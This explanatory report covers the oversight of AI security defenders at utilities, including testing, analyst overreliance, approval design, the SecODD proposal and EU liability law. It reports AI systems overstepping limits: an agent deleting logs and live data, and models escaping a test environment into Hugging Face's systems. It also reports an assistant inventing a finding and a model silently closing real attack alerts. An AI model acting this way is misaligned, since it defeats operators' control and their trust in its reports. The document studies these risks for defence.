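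A silent failure can look like an improvement. In an experiment in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model reviewed every alert from a detector and closed about 90 per cent of the false ones. It also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detector had caught, depending on the run. Analysts would have seen a much shorter queue, with nothing in it to show that those attacks were missing.

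People can narrow detection the same way. When a rule raises too many false alarms, an analyst usually adds an exclusion, such as "ignore the backup program". *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Contributors added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7 per cent were still in force after three years. Of the exclusions based on a file's location or name, 64 per cent would also cover an attacker who chose the right filename. People wrote these rules by hand, but an AI defender's list of trusted programs could grow the same way.

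### The alarm failure of August 2003

A blackout on 14 August 2003 left 50 million people in North America without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. AI was not involved, but a silent software failure contributed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct data, but operators relied on alarms to notice changes, and FirstEnergy had no alarm to warn them that the alarm software had failed.

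When the main server failed at 14:41, the stalled program moved to the backup server unchanged, and that server failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. Diagnostics showed every program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They never asked the control room whether alarms were arriving.

Operators had other clues. Wall charts drew flat lines because the pens kept repeating the last valid reading. At 14:32 a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly cut out, but the FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation that oversees the grid's reliability, found that more than 90 minutes passed before operators suspected the alarm software.

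The regional grid coordinator also had a silent failure that day. To fix a fault, an analyst had turned off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid. He fixed the fault but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

### Six checks

Each check below catches some silent failures and misses others.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
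| Heartbeat | The defender sends a signal every minute, and a separate system raises an alarm if it stops | A program that runs but detects nothing |
| Test attack | Staff stage a harmless attack and look for the right verdict and action | Failures that affect only other machines or attacks |
| Accuracy by asset type | Staff compare verdicts with later findings, separately for laptops, servers and controllers | Attacks that nobody ever discovers |
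| Drift alarm | A program watches for changes in the incoming data, the scores and the number of alerts | Attacks that look like normal activity |
| Protected log | Every input, verdict and action goes to a store that the defender can't edit | Anything that nobody reads |
| Second monitor | Another system watches the service using different data | Failures that affect both |

A heartbeat that only confirmed the program was running would not have caught FirstEnergy's failure. A better heartbeat reports how many records the defender has read and when the last one arrived. A test attack checks the whole chain, from collecting the data to carrying out the action. At the water company, staff could log in to a decoy account from an unusual country and check that the defender disables the account.

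*SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposed injecting synthetic attacks to measure how well a whole security centre performs, including its analysts. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, recommends simulating attacks continuously and opening a ticket for a person whenever the defender fails to block one. If tests are frequent, staff may start dismissing real alerts as tests, much as Nokia dismissed an alert at Optus as a side effect of planned work. Staff should therefore check each alert against a list of scheduled tests.

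CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log an AI's actions under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. This might have helped the analysts in Enriquez's account, who mistook Microsoft Defender's restrictions for a spreading attack. The log also needs protection from the AI, since an intruder who takes over the AI could otherwise use its permissions to erase the evidence.

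The agencies suggest using alternative sensors, including an operator's own senses, as a second monitor. A pressure gauge that doesn't use the network can show that a pump has stopped even if every screen shows it running. The gauge only helps if the operator believes it. FirstEnergy's neighbours phoned with correct data, but the operator trusted his own screen. The company should decide in advance to send someone to check whenever the monitors disagree.

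### How often to test

A silent failure lasts until a test or a real attack reveals it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive a simple approximation for equipment of this kind:

average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because a failure is about equally likely at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The table assumes one silent failure a year and a test that always reveals it.

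| Test interval | Share of time the defender is down unnoticed | Hidden hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 4% | 365 |
| Week | 1% | 84 |
| Day | 0.14% | 12 |
| Hour | 0.006% | 0.5 |

These figures do not include repair time. The approximation is accurate only when a failure between tests is unlikely. For yearly tests, it gives 50 per cent, while the exact answer is 37 per cent.

Real tests don't reveal everything. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, handle this by splitting failures into those that the regular test reveals and those that stay hidden until a complete overhaul. Suppose a daily test attack would reveal 80 per cent of silent failures, and only a full exercise once a year would find the rest:

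0.8 × 0.14% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

Nearly all hidden downtime comes from failures that the daily test can't detect. A monthly test that revealed 95 per cent of failures would reduce the total to about 6.5 per cent. Once tests are daily, the company would gain more by varying the attacks and the machines than by testing every hour.

Tests also have to come much more often than real attacks, or an attacker will probably find the failure first. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the rule of thumb that the rate of real demands multiplied by the test interval should be far below one. If a serious attack reaches the defender once a month, that product is exactly one with monthly testing and about 0.03 with daily testing.

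Shared faults limit the value of a second monitor, as they do for a second copy of the defender. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, two independent monitors that each fail silently once a year and are tested monthly would both be down about 0.2 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each monitor's failures came from shared faults that disabled both, the figure would be 0.6 per cent.

### Shadow mode and live trials

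A model can also be wrong from its first day. In shadow mode, a new model receives the same live data as the current defender and records what it would do, but cannot act. ISACA recommends measuring how far the AI's suggestions differ from the supervising analyst's decisions.

Suppose the water company's new model agrees with the analysts on 980 of 1,000 cases in a month. All 20 disagreements need investigation, since either the model or the analyst could be wrong. An analyst may know that the control room phoned the contractor, while the model may have linked two events that the analyst saw on different days. The 980 agreements may also include attacks that both missed. Analysts should decide each case before they see the model's suggestion, because otherwise they may just follow it.

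A model in shadow mode sends no commands, so shadow mode can't show what happens after an action. It would not have exposed the failed commands or the lost alerts in the Swedish cyber-range experiment. It also can't show whether an action would lead users to complain or attackers to change tactics.

A live trial, in which the model acts on a limited set of machines, can reveal all of this, but its mistakes affect real people. It therefore makes sense to start with shadow mode, then move to a live trial on machines where mistakes would do little harm. ISACA suggests letting the defender isolate development and test machines by itself, while a person approves any action on the machines that run the business. Neither stage is likely to include a flood or the yearly maintenance unless the company waits for one.

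### What analysts do with an AI's advice

Many security centres receive more alerts than people can read. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite one that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent were real attacks. In an experiment in *Cry Wolf* (2020), 51 people each classified 50 alerts in a median time of 15.6 minutes, or about 19 seconds an alert. At that speed, the centre would need 16 people working eight-hour shifts on its quietest day and 87 on its busiest to find between two and thirteen attacks a day.

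AI advice can help people judge intrusion alerts. In a small study in *ContextBuddy* (2025), participants were correct 86.5 per cent of the time with one round of AI guidance and 65.4 per cent without it, and they took 142 seconds per alert instead of 187. With repeated guidance, they were no more accurate than with none, but they always used that version last, which may have affected the result.

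The harder question is whether people notice when the advice is wrong. The best test so far is a randomised trial by Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, at Microsoft, which makes the AI in question. It asked 167 professional analysts to judge 25 suspicious emails each. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and its reasons, and the researchers had planted one wrong "malicious" verdict and one wrong "harmless" verdict in each person's queue. (A third group had its emails in the AI's order without knowing it.)

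| AI's verdict | What the table counts | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Analysts who reached the same verdict | 82% | 88% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 48% | 54% |
| "Harmless", correct | Analysts who reached the same verdict | 65% | 86% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Analysts who made the same mistake | 17% | 46% |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance, so analysts were not just approving whatever the AI called malicious. But analysts using the AI missed 46 per cent of the attacks that it called harmless, compared with 17 per cent for analysts working alone. The order of the emails may explain some of this gap, since the AI group saw most of the malicious ones first and may have relaxed afterwards.

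Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking the "harmless" pile and should leave it to the AI. This saves a lot of time. On the original emails, where the AI made no mistakes, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious ones per minute. But in the trial, people still caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the AI had missed, and nobody would catch these under Bono's proposal. If the AI missed 20 attacks in every 100, analysts who checked only the "malicious" pile would find about 70 of the 100, and those who checked everything would find about 81. The time saved may well matter more than the extra missed attacks when the task is sorting phishing emails, but logins to a pump controller are few enough for analysts to check them all.

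*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied real work instead of a test. Six experienced analysts at a university's security centre used an AI assistant on 108 tickets over three months. The assistant could look things up and draft reports but could not change anything. Analysts reused its text on 91 per cent of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67 per cent, so they were exercising some judgement. They often had context the assistant lacked, for instance that students routinely set up the kind of connection it flagged as suspicious.

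This is less reassuring about overreliance than Banstola and colleagues take it to be, because nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so errors that both the assistant and the analyst missed don't appear in the results. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." On 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the assistant's statement that it was uncertain, so later readers see a firmer verdict than the assistant gave. The assistant also once invented a suspicious web address that looked just like a real finding, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from.

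For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated overreliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. A few admitted that they did not always check the output. One manager said that when a model works well, colleagues come to trust it and eventually "skip the review, because it's easier". These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit Bono's results.

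### Human speed and machine speed

The median ticket in the university study took 11.5 minutes to close with the AI's help. The three analysts who handled most of the tickets had medians of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including any interruptions. Microsoft's software isolated the workstation at QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. The tasks differ, since an analyst closing a ticket also writes a report, but a person who had to investigate before approving the isolation would probably have taken several times as long as the software.

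A ten-minute decision is fast enough for the 29-minute average breakout time that CrowdStrike reports, but far too slow for the 27-second record. The analysts' times also leave out how long a ticket waits before anyone opens it. If one analyst is on duty, five tickets are ahead in the queue and each takes ten minutes, the decision arrives after an hour.

When a person only has to stop or reverse the defender's actions, the defender contains the attack at once, and the person's delay matters only if the action was a mistake. This works well for actions whose harm builds up slowly, but badly for an AI that directly controls equipment, where CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

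### Approval, interruption and reversal

Suppose the water company's defender orders 100 isolations of office computers in a year, and five are mistakes. Getting approval takes ten minutes, and reversing a mistaken isolation takes 30. If a person must approve each isolation and catches all five mistakes, the company avoids 150 minutes of needless outage but gives real attackers 950 extra minutes. Approval is worthwhile only if a minute of outage does more than about six times as much harm as a minute of extra access for an attacker, which is unlikely for an office computer. If the person catches only half of the mistakes, the outage has to do about 13 times as much harm.

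For the pump servers, by contrast, only five of the ten verdicts in the earlier example were correct. Requiring approval would give attackers 50 extra minutes of access but avoid 150 minutes of outage, so it is worthwhile if a minute of outage does more than a third as much harm as a minute of extra access.

| Action | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office laptop for 30 minutes | Act at once and let staff reverse it | Delay helps an intruder, and a mistake is cheap |
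| Disable an administrator's account | End the session at once, but ask before disabling the account | A brief interruption gives a person time to check |
| Isolate a pump server | Ask first | The control room may know of maintenance that explains the activity |

Requiring a person's approval before the defender acts helps most when requests are rare, the action is hard to undo, and the person has information the defender lacks. There also needs to be a rule for what happens if nobody answers a request. For the pump server, the defender might block new remote logins while it waits and keep calling people until somebody replies.

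Approval becomes a formality when requests are frequent or hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. An operator asked to approve "isolate host 10.4.2.17" has the same problem, and could judge the request much more easily if it read "cut off the server that controls pumps 3 to 6".

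More approval requests can even make the outcome worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safeguard that sends a reviewer five requests with one that sends hundreds. In its model, by the 300th harmless request the reviewer is tired enough to approve a dangerous one as well. The paper did not test this on people, but the effect is plausible. It also counts against a common wish among Thurner's interviewees that AI should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to humans, because more false alarms give those humans more to check.

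Experienced users of AI agents seem to move from approving actions to interrupting them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often than newcomers did, but also interrupted them more often. This is encouraging, although the figures are not specific to security work. People can interrupt an agent only if they notice that there is something to stop, so every automatic action at the water company should send a message to a named person on duty.

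Managers can test whether their reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI's output and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. It also suggests rotating staff between assisted and unassisted work. At the water company, a planted request might be to isolate a healthy pump server, with the command disconnected so that approving it does nothing. A handful of these tests will reveal only gross inattention, because if a reviewer wrongly approves three out of ten, their true error rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

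## Who may let the defender act, and who answers for it

Staff at the water company can approve or reverse the defender's actions only if somebody has decided in advance what it may do alone. That decision also affects who is responsible when the defender stops the pumps by mistake. The evidence on both questions is official advice, legislation, a few court cases and a research proposal with worked examples. None of it measures whether such rules make essential services safer.

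### An operating domain for a defender

Makers of self-driving cars define an "operational design domain" for each system, meaning the conditions in which it may drive, such as motorways in dry weather. Outside those conditions, a person takes over or the car stops safely. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal from two South Korean institutions, applies the idea to AI defenders. Its version has four dimensions, which the table illustrates with the paper's example of a company's security centre.

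| Dimension | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Test machines and accounts | Live accounts with special permissions, services that customers use |
| Times | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, new software releases |
| Data | Public, internal or of low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Actions | Watch, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke passwords across the whole organisation |

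The domain is a set of approved combinations:

domain ⊆ assets × times × data × actions

An operator can let the defender isolate a laptop at any hour but a billing server only in quiet periods. The operator can also approve temporary exceptions. For example, it might let the defender isolate a live server that is normally off limits when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that nobody has tampered with the system.

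The defender is always in one of four control states. Three of them correspond to tiers of obligations for the organisation that uses it.

| Control state | What the defender does | What the tier requires |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Proposes actions for a person to approve | Ordinary AI governance |
| Reversible | Takes actions that staff can undo within a set time | Risk assessment, logs, a way to override, rollback and safety updates |
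| High-impact | Takes serious actions that somebody authorised in advance, with a review afterwards | All of the proposal's safeguards, independent validation, financial cover and reports to a registry |
| Halt | Nothing, or as little as possible | No separate tier |

The comparison with cars is weakest when the system halts. A car parked on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but a service whose defender has halted is open to any attacker already inside. The water company would need another defence ready, such as older rule-based software, before it could treat halting as safe.

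Kang and colleagues also measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the defender within the time allowed, given the defender's control state and the time of day. An operator would estimate this probability from records of how quickly staff responded, whether the override worked and who was on call.

Suppose the water company sends test alerts at random hours and finds that a qualified person could have stopped the defender within five minutes in 95 per cent of tests during the eight-hour day shift, and in 60 per cent during the other sixteen hours. The average is about 72 per cent, but the 60 per cent figure is the one that applies to an isolation at 3 a.m. Even a high figure would not show that the person would have recognised a mistake. In Microsoft's trial, analysts with time to think still accepted many of the AI's wrong verdicts.

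### A migration mistaken for ransomware

In the proposal's first worked example, a defender detects a critical server renaming large numbers of files, which is typical of ransomware. The defender isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account that a program uses to log in. But the renaming was part of a bulk data migration that staff had approved, and isolating the server interrupts a service that customers use.

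Kang and colleagues audit the case in steps:

1. They classify the defender's control state as reversible, because staff could undo the isolation.
2. They check the domain. The operator had never told the defender about the migration, so the action fails this test.
3. They review the records of everyone involved. The operator failed to pass on its schedule of changes, and the supplier may have made the detector too sensitive to changes in the data. The company that runs the infrastructure had a duty to deliver usable logs.
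4. They check the other safeguards. The evidence is complete, a person could have intervened in time, and staff had rehearsed the rollback, so all three pass.
5. They set remedies. If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the defender may only advise. It needs two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and it loses its authority if it keeps making the same mistake on critical servers.

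The first remedy is the most important. A car can detect fog with its own cameras, but a defender can't tell from file activity alone that somebody approved a migration. If missing information counted as permission, the defender would leave its domain without any sign of it. The drawback of this remedy is that the defender could only give advice while its link to the schedule was broken.

The audit's result depends on how the auditor classifies the actions. The proposal elsewhere lists freezing a program's account on a critical system as a high-impact action, but the audit counts it as reversible. If the auditor had treated it as high-impact, the operator would have needed two people's approval for it in some cases, and the human oversight test might have failed.

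In the second example, a defender locks out an entire organisation. Maintenance has left the organisation's clocks slightly wrong, so people's one-time login codes stop matching. The defender mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes everybody's credentials before alerting a person. Kang and colleagues would take away the defender's authority to do this and require approval from both a security supervisor and the person in charge of accounts. While waiting for approval, the defender could slow logins or ask for further proof of identity.

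These audits are thought experiments. Kang and colleagues call the evaluation analytic and include no measurements from a working security centre, so every pass or fail follows from their assumptions about the scenario. They say operators would need to adjust the thresholds using trial runs and real incidents.

### Scoring the operator's responsibility

The proposal includes a score for how far the organisation using the defender should answer for an action:

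score = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + β × (1 − probability of timely override) + γ × (1 if another safeguard failed)

The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. With all three set to 1 and a 90 per cent chance of timely override, the migration case scores 1 + 0.1 + 0, or 1.1. If the operator had declared in advance that the defender could isolate live servers during migrations, the same outage would score 0.1. An operator could therefore improve its score by approving nearly every action in advance.

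The proposal partly prevents this by requiring an independent evaluator to test the defender within the declared domain. A test covering a very broad domain should be harder to pass, although that depends on how thorough the evaluator is. The score is also meant to organise an investigation rather than set damages. Kang and colleagues call the full set of safeguards a "safe harbor", but it doesn't give anyone legal immunity.

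### Advice on AI in operational technology

CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote the December 2025 guidance with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It advises that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT), because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning would cover a language model that decided whether to cut the link carrying a pump's emergency stop signal, even if the model's purpose was to stop an attacker. It doesn't cover decisions about an office laptop.

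For other kinds of control, the agencies tell operators to "limit" what AI does without a human in the loop, which is weaker than a ban. Where AI changes the logic that runs equipment, they want safety thresholds or separate sensors to trigger points where a person can step in. They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance or safety falls too low.

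The guidance doesn't suggest figures for a defender, so each operator must choose its own. The water company might return to its rule-based system if the defender relies on data more than five minutes old, fails two test attacks in a row, or makes a single mistaken isolation on the pump network. An independent program should enforce the first two limits, since a defender can fail silently.

Much of the advice is about contracts, which should require vendors to disclose where their products contain AI, report any sign that it can take inappropriate action, and let operators switch AI features off. Operators should also ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor. These terms would have helped the administrators whose accounts were blocked by a new Microsoft Entra feature in 2025.

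### The Five Eyes advice on agents

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published their first joint guidance on AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Containment here means limiting the damage an agent can do, rather than cutting off a suspect device.

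An AI defender should have only the permissions its task requires, and it should not be able to change them. The people who design or operate it, not the defender, should decide which actions need approval. A person should approve high-impact actions before the defender takes them. Operators should extend its authority in stages as evidence accumulates and reduce it after failures.

One of the guidance's invented examples shows why permissions matter more than instructions. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even though its job doesn't require this. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes a real case in which a technology company's agent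 deleted live data while trying to fix a problem, despite standing instructions not to run destructive commands. That agent was not a security agent, but a defender with similar access could make the same mistake.

The guidance is not entirely consistent about how much agents should do. Its introduction recommends using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out containment on most critical assets. Later it recommends that both a person and several agents approve high-stakes actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organisations to go further. The guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models, so it applies mostly by analogy to the many products that already isolate devices automatically using older kinds of machine learning.

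Both documents are advisory. The December guidance describes any action under it as voluntary, and the May guidance is general information rather than legal advice. They may still have indirect legal effects. Crowell & Moring expects the May guidance to influence what the US government requires of its suppliers, and suggests that organisations use the threat lists cited in the guidance to build a "defensible record" of the risks they considered. An operator that ignored the advice would have more to explain after an outage, even though ignoring it broke no rule.

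### Where the EU AI Act stops

The European Union's AI Act is binding and puts its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, one high-risk category covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

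Recital 55 of the Act suggests that an AI defender at a waterworks falls outside this category. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify as safety components. A recital explains how to interpret a law and doesn't create a rule by itself, but the Commission follows this one in its draft guidelines. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the category applies only if the operator is a designated critical entity under the CER directive, so the same product could be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

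The Commission gives the example of a system that watches the communication networks of an electricity grid and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The system runs independently of the technology that controls the grid, and the Commission does not consider it high-risk. That is reasonable, since a false alarm there takes up some of an analyst's time. The example does not settle the hardest case, a defender that acts without staff and can interfere with the equipment, for instance by isolating a pump controller. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, so the recital appears to exclude it, although its mistakes could endanger people.

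The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, makes the answer less certain. It added a rule that AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. A lawyer could argue that this covers a defender with authority over pumps. Another could argue that the rule only limits a new exemption for convenience and efficiency features, and that the infrastructure category still depends on what the provider intended the system to do. The second reading seems closer to the text, but nobody can be sure until a court or the final guidelines settle it.

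A defender built into a regulated product can become high-risk by another route. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that for such products, an error such as a false negative can make the AI a safety component, whatever its provider intended. The product must also require an outside safety assessment. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines list cybersecurity AI as potentially covered by this route. An example might be a defender in a hospital's infusion pump that blocks suspicious commands and mistakenly blocks a nurse's genuine change of dose. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was consulting on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

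None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment postponed them from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Kind of system | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

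Other systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. That exemption is hard to apply to a defender whose vendor retrains it every month. Each retraining may change little, but after two years the product could behave quite differently from the original exempt version.

### What other EU law covers

If the AI Act doesn't apply, the operator still has duties under NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity. It covers energy, transport, health, drinking water and other sectors, whether or not an organisation uses AI. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024. (Banks follow a separate regulation, DORA, on much the same subjects.)

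NIS2 requires organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to prepare backups and plans for keeping the service running. Senior managers must approve these measures and can be liable if the organisation breaks the rules. The directive counts events that compromise a service's availability as incidents, so a serious outage could qualify even without an attacker if the defender caused it by isolating a system by mistake. The operator would then have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and usually a final report within a month.

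The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates makers of software and connected devices. Most of its duties start in December 2027. One of them is to minimise a product's harmful effects on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. A regulator could plausibly apply this to a defender that isolates the wrong server.

Together these laws cover much of this subject, but neither sets a maximum rate of mistaken containments or requires a person to approve containment. The water company's managers would have to set those rules themselves and might have to defend them later. Kang and colleagues describe a similar gap in South Korea, where the AI law, in force since January 2026, and official security guidance provide principles but don't specify which actions an operator may delegate to a defender.

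### Operator, vendor and service provider

Kang and colleagues assign duties according to who could have prevented or detected a failure. The table adapts their scheme.

| Who | Main duties | Records that would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Set the domain, staff the approvals, rehearse overrides and rollback | Versions of the domain, approval logs, reports of drills |
| Vendor | Test the model, disclose its limits, deliver safe updates | Model versions, test results, update history |
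| Security service provider | Watch the alerts, pass on problems in time, preserve data | Escalation logs, reports on agreed response times |
| Cloud or login provider | Deliver reliable logs | Delivery records |

Any of these organisations could be responsible for the lockout of the water company's contractor. If the company never told the defender that the contractor worked from abroad, it would bear most of the fault. If the vendor had changed the threshold the day before without telling anyone, the vendor would bear much of it. If an outside firm watched the alerts at night and ignored the contractor's calls for two hours, it would have to answer for the delay but not for the original mistake.

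Telling these cases apart requires good records. The May guidance warns that when several agents share a task, their scattered logs and obscure reasoning can make it hard to find which part caused an error. Kang and colleagues want the defender's protected log to link every action to the versions of the model, instructions and policy that produced it. Without such a log, each organisation could blame the others, and the water company might struggle to prove that a vendor's update was at fault.

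Contracts often cap what a vendor owes, so a sensible division of responsibility doesn't determine who pays. Suppose the company pays $100,000 a year for the defender, the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, and a faulty update causes $2 million in losses. Even if the vendor accepts all the blame, the company bears $1.9 million.

The dispute between Delta Air Lines and CrowdStrike tests contractual limits on liability. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after the July 2024 update and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike blamed the airline for its slow recovery and said their contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which could get around the cap. Delta may also try to prove computer trespass, since it said it had turned off automatic updates and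 never authorised this one. No AI decision was involved, but a customer could make both arguments about an AI defender that its vendor retrains remotely.

Regulators tend to pursue the operator because it is the party with duties to the public. After the Optus outage in Australia, the regulator took Optus to court, although its contractor Nokia had chosen the faulty procedure. If the regulator wins, Optus may be able to recover some of the cost from Nokia, depending on their contract.

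People harmed by an outage may have a claim against the vendor too. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product and cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because a defective defender cut off the medication server could seek compensation from the defender's maker. The patient would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was negligent. The rules don't let the hospital claim its own lost income, so it would have to rely on its contract.

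### Do strict limits help attackers?

The strongest objection to these limits is that attackers don't follow them. No approval process could keep up with the 27-second intrusion CrowdStrike recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that attackers now build AI models into their tools to automate reconnaissance and launch attacks at scale.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several of its models on a hacking benchmark with the usual safeguards off. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A defender that had to wait ten minutes for permission to act could fall far behind such an attacker.

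Attackers can also exploit limits on a defender if they can predict when those limits apply. Suppose the water company's defender is only allowed to advise during maintenance and migrations, which take up ten hours a week. About 6 per cent of randomly timed attacks would then come when the defender can't act. An attacker who had read the maintenance calendar could time every attack for those hours.

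The responsibility score in *SecODD* adds to the problem because it applies only to actions the defender took. An operator can get a bad score for a mistaken isolation, but not for an attack that succeeded while the defender waited. Managers judged by such a score would have a reason to set the defender's limits too strictly. Recording the damage done during each wait as well as the damage from each mistaken action would make the comparison fairer.

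Limits on harmful actions don't have to slow harmless ones. During maintenance, the defender could still end a suspicious session, ask for a second proof of identity or block one outside address for ten minutes. The operator can also authorise some stronger actions in advance, so that nobody has to approve them during the attack. Waiting for approval to isolate the backup server in the earlier example would make no sense, because isolation would do little harm and could prevent a huge loss.

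The July test also supports the case for limits. OpenAI's models reached their goal by a route nobody had authorised, and a defender with a goal of its own might do the same. Drawing on the incident, the Australian agency said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but it recommended requiring human approval for high-impact actions and granting more autonomy only as confidence in the systems grows.

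This reply works less well when the only action that would stop the attack could also badly damage the service, as when ransomware is spreading from a hospital's last medication server. The hospital's doctors and security staff can at least decide together in advance whether to risk an outage or a wider infection, and the hospital can name a person on each shift who may overrule that decision.
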